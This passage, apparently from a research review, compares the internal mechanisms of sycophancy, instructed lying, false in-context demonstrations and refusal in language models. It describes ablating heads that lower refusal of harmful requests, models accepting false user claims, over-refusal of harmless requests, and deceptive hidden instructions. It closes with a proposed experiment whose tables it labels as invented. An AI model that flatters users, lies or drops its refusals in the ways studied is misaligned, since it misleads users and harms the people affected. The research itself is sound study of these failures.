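Qwen3-8B complicates the comparison further. Setting its shared heads to zero *lowered* agreement by 61 points, but replacing their outputs with average values left agreement at 100%, so the drop may come from the unnatural zero values. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50% throughout, which is what guessing would give if half the statements are true. Its stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the intervention spared its knowledge.

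At 70 billion parameters, averaging out the shared heads had no clear effect on agreement, but removing a direction from the residual stream raised Llama-3.3-70B's agreement by 27 percentage points. Pandey calls this the sycophancy direction, though it mainly tracks whether the user is wrong. Pandey suggests that larger models may spread the signal over more components.

A test of 16 feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-72B found further routes to the output. Removing some late blocks pushed the model strongly towards agreement, while removing others pushed it towards disagreement. Neither effect corresponded to how much the block influenced the shared heads. In GPT-J, by contrast, late feed-forward blocks hardly affected the copying of false labels.

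### Training that changes the answer and leaves the signal

Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer training on top. Between the two versions, agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%. The share of top heads common to both tasks fell only from 79% to 71%, and removing the direction for a mistaken user had a larger effect in the newer version.

Pandey also trained two smaller models to correct users. Agreement with users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts still separated true from false statements about as well as before. Its score changed by at most 0.026 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

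Zhao and colleagues similarly found that training models to comply with harmful requests barely changed the models' harmfulness scores. In both cases, brief training changed the response far more than it changed the measured internal signal. This is the closest resemblance between sycophancy and refusal, and it supports half of the independent-change condition. However, the probe scores are averages, so they don't establish whether the signal persisted on individual prompts.

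### Whether the heads share a direction as well

Pandey also tested opinions on questions with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Agreeing with these opinions involves many of the same heads, but the direction these heads write is almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, so shared heads don't imply a single signal for truth.

Ying and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found limited overlap between how models represent truth and sycophancy, even for factual claims. Pandey reports that their truth probes scored only 0.59 to 0.62 (0.5 is chance) on sycophancy in chat models. Pandey's own probes, trained on sycophancy and tested on isolated claims, scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

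Pandey attributes the conflict to the kind of probe, arguing that a probe trained on the whole residual stream picks up details specific to one task, while the difference between two averages keeps what the tasks have in common. This is plausible, but the paper describes the probe behind the 0.83 as a difference of averages in one passage and as a classifier trained on the residual stream in another. The second kind is the one that supposedly fails to transfer. Differences between models or prompts could explain the conflict equally well.

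The claim that sycophancy and lying share heads is compatible with the claim that they share directions only to a limited extent. A detector for false statements could fail on sycophancy even if the same heads are active in both.

### No measurement of false induction heads

Pandey presents the findings as an extension of the work by Halawi and colleagues and argues that the override they found is not a separate induction-head mechanism. The study didn't test this directly, since it used no prompts with false demonstrations and didn't compute prefix-matching scores for the shared heads. Its evidence for the link comes from instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood.

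In seven models, the importance of attention heads for sycophancy correlated with their importance for instructed lying, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. The top heads overlapped less than in the main comparison, with a median overlap of 36%. Even a perfect overlap would only connect sycophancy with lying on request, which a model can do without copying a label from a similar example.

The top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to the same punctuation and template tokens whether the user is right or wrong, so the two cases differ in the information the heads pick up from those tokens. False induction heads, by contrast, are class-sensitive.

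### The mid-layer peak and its absence at 70B

The main evidence for an override across layers is a logit-lens analysis of three models. Pandey divided prompts containing a false claim by whether the model agreed with the claim, then measured the gap between the two groups' average log-odds at each layer.

| Model | Largest gap | Layer of largest gap | Gap at the output | Excess over the output |
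|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peak in the smaller models as a correct answer that later layers override, and its absence in Llama-3.1-70B as a sign that larger models distribute the process. But a gap between two groups of prompts doesn't show which answer the model favours in either group. Two invented cases illustrate the problem, where a positive score means the model favours the correct answer and a negative score means it favours agreement.

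| Case | Middle layer: resisted / gave in | Gap | Output: resisted / gave in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | +10 / +8 | 2 | +10 / −6 | 16 |
| No override | +14 / −6 | 20 | +5 / −4 | 9 |

In the first case, the model favours the correct answer on all prompts until late layers reverse that preference on some of them, so the gap is widest at the output. In the second, the gap peaks in the middle layers even though no group of prompts switches answers. GPT-J's results, which diverge only after the critical layer, resemble the first case.

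The peak is therefore weak evidence for an override, and its absence in the 70B model is weak evidence against one. Plotting the score for just the prompts where the model gave in would show whether the model favoured the right answer at any layer. The trend with model size is also uncertain, because the three models come from different families, and Mistral-7B's peak is only two layers below the output.

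### When the preference for the right answer never forms

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains roughly the plot that the previous analysis lacks. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with and without a user's opinion favouring a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time.

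At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they used the logit lens to score the four options, then rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. When the user gave no opinion, the model had no clear preference in the first ten layers and favoured the correct answer from about layers 16 to 19. When the user gave an opinion, the model moved towards the user's answer over the same layers and never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

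Despite the paper's title, something seems to prevent the correct judgment from forming, since the lens shows none for the later layers to override. The lens could still miss a judgment that isn't in next-word format.

Wang and colleagues also swapped states between prompts with and without the opinion. This changed many answers in both directions, but in Llama-3.1-8B they made the swap at layer 32, the last one. The answer is nearly finished by then, so the swap can't show where the model formed it.

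Models agreed more often with an opinion introduced by "I believe" than with the same opinion attributed to someone else, by 13.6% on average. This suggests that the response depends on more than the presence of a false option. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

The tracing study by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, goes beyond the logit lens. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user endorses a wrong option. For each question, the researchers compared three prompts:

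1. The *plain* prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model picks, say, option D.
2. The *deceptive* prompt adds that the user believes the answer is B, and the model picks B.
3. The *label-swapped* prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of the two options. The model again picks B, which is now correct.

The last two prompts lead the model to give the same letter for different reasons, so comparing them separates how it processes an opinion from how it normally finds an answer.

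The researchers replaced the last token's state in the second and third prompts with its state in the plain prompt, one layer at a time. If $\Delta$ is the score of the plain answer minus the score of the changed answer, the effect of a replacement at layer $l$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

"Target" means the prompt that receives the replacement. A value of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the replacement fully restored the plain answer's lead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on label-swapped prompts stays near 0 until layer 17 and then jumps, while the effect on deceptive prompts starts rising at about layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer there.

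Chen and colleagues then found two groups of attention heads. *Opinion heads*, below layer 17, matter only when the user states an opinion. *Answer retrieval heads*, from layer 17 up, matter in both comparisons. Probes could recover the user's answer from the opinion heads, but not the correct answer. The retrieval heads carried whichever answer the model went on to give.

Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output on the plain prompt reduced sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B from 100% to 13.5%. Setting one head to zero raised accuracy on the deceptive prompts from 0% to as much as 44%, and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 percentage points. In the other two models, more heads carry the opinion.

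Removing these heads reduces errors, as removing false induction heads does, but here the misleading information arrives early and the late heads then retrieve the answer it points to. In this account, the late stage works normally on a biased input, and there is no evidence that it discards a correct answer. Jiao and colleagues' results with one corrupted example are similar, since removing early-to-middle heads sometimes helped more than removing late ones.

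The opinion heads aren't ordinary copying heads either. Seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B met both criteria for induction heads, and none of them was among the top ten opinion heads. Copying a word from the prompt also can't explain why eight of the ten stayed in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by writing "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen".

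The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, which apparently conveys little without the original prompt. When the researchers moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original user's answer about one-fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did.

This is strong evidence about the last token, where the study made all its replacements. But the answer options come earlier and have their own residual streams, which could encode which option is right even while the opinion redirects the retrieval.

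### Doubt without an alternative answer

A user can also challenge a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" without proposing another. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that only four of the top ten early heads for this challenge were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others strongly encoded the correct answer after the challenge, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress that answer.

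This resembles an override more closely than agreement with a stated opinion does, because the correct answer is present while the model moves away from it. But the model has already written that answer in the conversation, so the heads may be reading it from the text. There is also little evidence from models other than Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer on so few questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

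A single reporting stage for all sycophancy is unlikely if two ways of challenging the same answer involve different heads. The heads for stated opinions originate in pretraining. Seven of the chat model's top ten were already in the top ten in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest heads in the chat model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the retrieval heads hardly changed. Chat training seems to have amplified a response to assertions that the base model already had.

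The results differ from Pandey's partly because of method. Pandey contrasted wrong opinions with correct ones, which picks out heads that respond to whether a claim is true. Chen and colleagues contrasted prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that respond to what the user believes. They criticise Pandey's contrast on these grounds and suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness. Both findings could then be right, with opinion heads pushing towards the user's answer, the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B pushing against it, and the outcome depending on which push is stronger. This would be parallel competition, much like that between continuation heads and safety heads in refusal.

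### Three stages that don't begin with a judgment of truth

Another account divides sycophancy into stages, but its first stage represents something else. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a Gemma 2 model personas that would agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They compared the model's states under each persona with its states under a neutral one in 948 situations involving social pressure.

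The three modes were easiest to separate at layer 18, but removing a mode's directions there had little effect. Removing them had the largest effect at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for conflict avoidance. Under the logit lens, the modes predicted nearly identical words until about layer 23, and word choice peaked around layers 32 and 33.

The early state only identifies how the model is about to agree. It doesn't track whether the user's claim is true, so it can't be the correct judgment that sycophancy contradicts, even though the sequence looks like a judgment followed by a report. Different system prompts should also leave traces that probes can distinguish. Jain and colleagues partly address this concern with scenarios that contain no persona, where probes still identified the mode 96.7% of the time.

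The later effects were small in absolute terms. Even at its largest, the effect of removing the directions was less than 7% of the effect of blanking the entire layer. But adding them to a neutral run reproduced most of the behaviour for two of the three modes, so here too a direction that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily one the model relies on.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

A model that changes its answer in response to an opinion may have revised its judgment. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models agree with false claims as part of a generally useful process of adjusting their answers to new information. On this view, the error is giving an unsupported claim too much weight.

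Researchers tested four recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They then told the models that the user or another source endorsed a wrong option. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. When told how often a source had been right in the past, the models followed more accurate sources more often. If the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

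By contrast, a user's claims of expertise had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter models. The results may differ partly because the models differ in age and size, and partly because one study varied the user's self-description while the other introduced outside sources.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea that a model knows the answer but says what the user wants to hear. They told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user in the moment. The result doesn't rule out a mechanical override, since a late component could outweigh a correct judgment regardless of who reads the answer.

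The researchers then estimated how much removing each weight in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would reduce sycophantic answers. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks and set 1,000 of the rest, about one in ten million, to zero. Sycophancy fell on new questions and new wordings, and general performance stayed close to its original level. But the models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when the source would have corrected a mistake.

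When the researchers selected weights using only prompts about reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched those selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share a substantial portion of these weights, but not all.

The result most relevant to false demonstrations comes from a control task in which the models classified texts using arbitrary labels whose meaning they could learn only from examples in the prompt. Removing the sycophancy weights left this ability essentially unchanged. Copying heads help with this kind of task, so the result suggests that sycophancy and learning from labelled examples depend on different components. No other result in these studies comes closer to testing both in the same model. However, the examples had consistent labels, and the researchers didn't test labels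 that contradict what the model already knows.

If the updating account is right, many sycophantic answers report a changed judgment and aren't overrides. This fits the missing early preference in Llama-3.1-8B, but it fits Qwen3-8B less well, because that model's internal states still distinguish true claims from false ones while it accepts them all. A model could represent a claim as seeming false and still give more weight to the user's word. "Updating" and "override" would then describe the same computation at different levels.

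### Lies that take shape over the template tokens

Instructed lying gives the clearest information about the token position at which a lie starts to form. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the template tokens, so the model had begun to form a lie before it reached the position where it writes the first word.

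They then disabled parts of the model and scored how well it still lied over 200 examples. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. Around layer 10, the template tokens take in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the instruction to lie.
3. Feed-forward blocks in roughly the first 15 layers process this information over the template tokens.
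4. Around layer 13, the last token reads the result.

Blocking these steps made the lies worse, and disabling the feed-forward blocks often made the model tell the truth. According to Huan and colleagues, honest answers don't depend on the template tokens in the same way.

Refusal has a similar location, the end-of-prompt token, and a similar depth, since Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction worked best at layer 11 in the closely related Llama 3. In both behaviours, the model seems to combine the content of a request with how it should respond shortly before it answers.

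The shared location is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. The template tokens are a convenient place for any computation that needs both the question and an instruction, because they come after the whole request. Honest answers are a limited control because they require no change to the ordinary answer. Asking the model for the second-largest city, or for the answer in French, would show whether the template tokens are used specifically for lying or for changing the ordinary answer in any way.

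Huan and colleagues also searched for attention heads whose removal reduces lying. Setting 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads to zero reduced its false answers to the rate of its ordinary mistakes. When asked for made-up facts about Jeff Bezos, the model with 20 heads removed accurately described him as the founder of Amazon.

This repair shifts the model's answers in the same direction as removing false induction heads does, but it has a simpler explanation. If some of these heads carry the instruction to lie, removing them is like deleting that instruction from the prompt. The model would then answer honestly whether or not it had worked out the truth while it was lying.

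To lie reliably about Australia's capital, a model has to avoid saying "Canberra", so it probably uses the correct answer somewhere. One test would be to replace that answer internally and check whether the model now avoids a different city. Even if it did, the model would be applying a rule to its judgment because it was instructed to, which makes instructed lying closer to off-by-one addition than to an unprompted failure. Showing a direct link to refusal would require silencing the 12 lying heads on harmful requests and checking whether this changes refusals more than silencing other heads from the same layers does.

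## Putting the two cases through the same tests

The table applies the four conditions for a judgment-then-report architecture to prompts with permuted labels and to refusals. "Met" means that an experiment on that case directly supports the whole condition. "Partly met" means that the evidence covers half of the condition, covers only some models, or comes from a closely related task.

| Condition | False demonstrations | Refusal |
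|---|---|---|
| Formation | Partly met: GPT-J's middle layers lean towards the right label; the causal evidence comes from other models with unrelated labels | Met: harm is readable at the end of the request, and steering it changes answers about harm in Qwen 2 and Llama 3 |
| Persistence | Untested: the published probes cover prompts that models mostly answer correctly | Partly met: the harm score stays right for 94% of accepted harmful requests in Llama 2, but for 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2 |
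| Independent change | Untested: removing heads changes the label, but nobody read the judgment again afterwards | Partly met: training changes refusals and leaves the harm score; adding harm without causing refusal worked only in Llama 3.1 |
| Ordinary use | Partly met: the output follows an inserted answer in four newer models, with unrelated labels | Partly met: adding harm makes Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, but has much less effect in Llama 2 and Qwen 2 |

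No cell is marked "not met", so the evidence doesn't rule out this architecture in either case. But it fully supports only one of the eight cells, and even there the state might track alarming words more than harm. Frank's results are somewhat reassuring, because in Qwen3-8B the same keyword produces different detection scores depending on how the question frames it. But his signal is for political sensitivity, not harm.

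A wrong output is an override only if the correct judgment persists. For false demonstrations with permuted labels, persistence is one of the two conditions that haven't been tested, so we don't yet know whether the wrong outputs they produce are overrides.

### Where the cases differ

In GPT-J, the wrong label replaces the right one between layers at a single token, whereas in the chat models harm is readable at one token and refusal at a later one. Part of this difference comes from the researchers' methods. Halawi and colleagues decoded only the last token of each prompt, so they could not have found the right label at an earlier position, such as the last word of a film review. Zhao and colleagues averaged their harmfulness and refusal scores over all layers, which hides any order across layers. Their layer-by-layer results do show such an order in Llama 2, where states at the end-of-prompt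 token group by whether the model refuses only in the later layers.

Research on the two cases also comes closest to overlapping in Llama 2. Halawi and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base model. Its accuracy with correct demonstrations diverges from its accuracy with false ones at layers 13 to 17 of 32, and stopping after layer 19 beats the full model on all 14 datasets. In the chat version, Deng and colleagues found the most important heads for refusing or continuing at layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The overlap in layers suggests the two failures may be related, but many unrelated computations also happen around the middle of a network. None of these groups measured both failures in the same model.

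The errors also have different origins, since a false label comes from the prompt and the link between harm and refusal comes from training. Frank describes four models in which probes detect political sensitivity with 94–99% accuracy on unfamiliar topics. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, whereas GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. Models can therefore detect the same thing and respond to it very differently. The two cases could still be organised the same way, because a later stage could take its rule from either the prompt or training.

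A more serious difference is how the output goes wrong. False demonstrations add a push towards a wrong word, whereas when a chat model answers a harmful request, the push towards refusal is often too weak or missing. Over-refusal is closer to the false-demonstration case, because the model adds a refusal that its harm judgment doesn't support.

The difference between base and chat models matters less than it first appears, because the false-demonstration effect also occurs in instruction-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. But these experiments didn't measure refusals, and a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones.

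Over-refusal also gives the clearest sign that a second route to refusal can bypass the model's judgment of harm. Llama 2 refused some harmless requests in the test, and its harm score was on the harmless side for all of them. If refusal depended on that score alone, the model would have accepted these requests, so something else must contribute, perhaps a direct response to alarming words.

False induction heads may be a similar bypass if they find matching examples by surface resemblance. Halawi and colleagues suggest that these heads may instead occur late because the model doesn't encode whether each example's label is correct until after the critical layers. In that case, the heads would use a judgment about the examples, but not necessarily one about the new item.

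Removing the false induction heads makes GPT-J more accurate after false demonstrations, because those heads cause errors. The Phi-4-mini heads prevent errors, so removing them makes the model refuse far fewer harmful requests. The proper counterpart of a false induction head is therefore a continuation head, whose removal makes harmful answers less common.

The two cases differ even when the right counterparts are compared. GPT-J's judgment of a review is already close to a label word, so it can reach the output with little further processing. A judgment of harm has to be turned into a refusal, and without the heads that do this, the model answers the request.

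### A common stage for explicit reports

Anthropic's research on its Claude models provides evidence that many kinds of report draw on the same internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for states that a model can put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which separate brain processes exchange information through a shared workspace with limited capacity.

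They used the Jacobian lens, which for each layer $\ell$ averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the final layer. The average is over 1,000 texts and covers the effects of a change at token $t$ on that token and every later token $t'$. Combining $J_\ell$ with the unembedding matrix gives each word a direction that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. The *J-space* part of a state is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

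In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced part of the item's internal representation with the matching part of another item's, either in the J-space or in the rest of the state. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

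Some uses of information don't depend on this stage. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap consistently changed explicit answers but hardly affected continuations.

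This is good evidence of a common stage for explicit reports, but it doesn't show that the two cases here share one. Sonnet could still classify sentiment almost normally after the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, which suggests that labelling a film review doesn't need this stage. However, they kept the directions for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, which would usually include the label words when the model answers. Swapped labels may also depend on the J-space more than ordinary ones do, because the model has to apply an unfamiliar rule.

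The evidence for refusal is suggestive. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" appear in the chat-trained model's J-space while it is still processing the message. At the same token, the base model's J-space contains "pain" and "now". A judgment of danger on the user's own words fits Zhao and colleagues' account, and the difference between the two models suggests that chat training helps produce that judgment.

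In an experiment closer to refusal itself, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked. The model then more often refused hidden instructions to deceive users, even when it wasn't asked to reflect. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, where 1 means openly pursuing the hidden aim. Removing 63 ethics-related directions from the J-space raised the score to 0.23. Part of this behaviour therefore depends on concepts the model can put into words, although a hidden instruction to deceive differs from a user's harmful request.

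The closest thing to an override in the paper involves preferences. The researchers began Sonnet's answer with an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they began its answer with a factual error or a clearly wrong claim about someone else's preference, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. A model can therefore have a readable objection in its J-space and still produce an answer that goes against it, but this experiment didn't test whether the objection affects anything later.

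The distinction between explicit reports and automatic behaviour raises a problem for the refusal case. A chat model's answer to "Could this user prompt cause harm?" is an explicit report and may draw on the J-space, while refusal may have become automatic through training. If so, the reply inversion task would reveal a real judgment of harm that the model doesn't use when it refuses.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens tends to show the likely final answer before the model has worked out the steps to it. This adds to the doubt about the correct early labels that Belrose and colleagues found with that lens.

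### The case for a shared organisation

In both cases, one internal state can lead to different words depending on what the prompt asks for. When Tao and colleagues inserted answers into a new prompt, the model expressed them in that prompt's labels. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction produced either a refusal or "Certainly", depending on the question. Both results fit a state that isn't yet tied to particular words and a later process that chooses words to suit the task. Training chat models to comply also changed their responses while hardly affecting the harm score, which would be expected if the training altered only the later process.

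However, this organisation may be too common to be informative. Any model that can answer different questions about a text probably represents the content before it selects the words. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar for sports, languages and animals. Two tasks can share this organisation and still fail for unrelated reasons. These experiments also don't involve overrides, because the models' answers were mostly correct before the interventions.

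### The case for mere resemblance

The argument against a shared organisation is that the errors in the two cases may have different causes. Permuted demonstrations use wrong labels but assign them by a consistent rule. With random labels, which follow no such rule, GPT-J's accuracy gap falls from 28 percentage points to 15, and the known heads account for only about a quarter of that gap. Much of the original effect may therefore come from the model following the rule in the examples. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the harm score often misses the harmful requests that the models accept, so many of those errors may be failures to recognise harm. If so, a single account of overrides would explain little of either case.

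This argument shows that many errors aren't overrides, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones differ in kind. Llama 2 still detects harm in nearly all the harmful requests it accepts, and random labels still lower GPT-J's accuracy when it has no rule to follow. The same stage could also fail either because its input is wrong or because another component outweighs it.

The two arguments are compatible, because models could produce correct answers through a similar sequence of stages in both cases and still make errors for different reasons.

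### A proposed experiment

Producing both failures in one chat model would help decide between these views. The experiment below is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 is a good starting point. Its base version shows the false-demonstration effect, and its harm score usually stays correct even when the model responds wrongly. It also usually identifies harmful requests as harmful when asked. Its small size also helps, because the most influential single head had more effect in the smaller model in all four pairs of related models that Frank compared. Researchers would still need to repeat the experiment in newer models, since Llama 2 dates from 2023.

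1. Show the model a list of requests with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", then ask it to label a new request. Use correct, swapped and random labels in separate runs, and compare only the scores of the two label words, so that a refusal to take part doesn't count as a label.
2. Send the same new requests in separate conversations as ordinary requests, and count refusals.
3. Calculate the harmfulness direction from ordinary requests. Use it to score each new request inside the labelling prompt, especially when the model gives the wrong label. Check the later layers at the final token with a probe trained on prompts with correct labels.
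4. Find false induction heads using toy examples about vegetables and sports. Replace their outputs with average values, then measure labels and refusals again.
5. Find routing heads by activation interchange between refused and accepted requests. Replace the outputs of a group of them across several layers, because removing one gate rarely changes the answer, and repeat both measurements.

As controls, the researchers would remove equal numbers of random heads from the same layers and measure performance on an unrelated task. They should also send the ordinary requests with the labelled list earlier in the prompt. Without the list, a copying head has no examples to copy, so if removing it has no effect, it may have been inactive.

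Suppose the harm score marks 90 of 100 harmful requests as harmful after demonstrations with correct labels. If it still marks about 90 after demonstrations with swapped labels, including most of the requests the model labels wrongly, the internal judgment survives. If it marks only 50, the demonstrations have probably changed the judgment itself, leaving little for a later stage to override. Random labels would then show how many errors remain when the model has no consistent rule to follow.

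For the head removals, suppose the unaltered model wrongly labels 70 of 100 harmful requests after swapped demonstrations, and refuses 60 of the same 100 when they are sent as ordinary requests. The set includes jailbreaks, so removing heads could raise or lower the number of refusals. Suppose also that removing random heads changes either number by at most three. The real experiment would need several hundred requests, because with 100 a difference of about ten could be chance.

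Each table below gives invented counts out of 100 for one possible outcome. In this one, both groups of heads affect both tasks.

| Heads removed | Wrong labels | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| False induction heads | 35 | 85 |
| Routing heads | 85 | 20 |

If removing false induction heads makes both outputs more accurate, removing routing heads makes both less accurate, and performance on the unrelated task stays normal, that would be good evidence that the two cases share components.

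In another outcome, each group affects only its own task.

| Heads removed | Wrong labels | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| False induction heads | 35 | 61 |
| Routing heads | 69 | 20 |

The components would then be separate, but they could still be organised in the same way. To test this, researchers could subtract the harmfulness direction from the model's activations on a harmful request that follows swapped demonstrations. If the label changes from "harmless" to "harmful", the model uses its harm judgment and reverses it. If the label stays "harmless" despite a clear fall in the harm score, copying probably bypasses the judgment.

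Repeating the subtraction with the heads' attention held fixed would show whether the judgment works by selecting which examples to copy. Subtracting the same direction from ordinary harmful requests would test whether refusal also depends on it. The reply inversion task would check that the subtraction hasn't merely suppressed refusal words. The two cases share an organisation only if both outputs depend on the judgment.

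The routing heads might also affect both tasks while the false induction heads affect only labels.

| Heads removed | Wrong labels | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| False induction heads | 35 | 61 |
| Routing heads | 50 | 20 |

With two labels, guessing would produce about 50 errors. The supposed routing heads may therefore carry part of the harm judgment, as Llama 2's safety heads seem to. Without that part, the model couldn't apply even the swapped rule. The two tasks would then use the same judgment, but not necessarily the same reporting stage.

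Finally, the false induction heads might affect both tasks while the routing heads affect only refusals.

| Heads removed | Wrong labels | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| False induction heads | 35 | 85 |
| Routing heads | 69 | 20 |

The copying heads would then also act as continuation heads. The two kinds of error would share a cause even though the model produces correct labels and correct refusals through different components. Removing the copying heads could reduce both kinds of error, but might also weaken the model's ability to learn from accurate examples.
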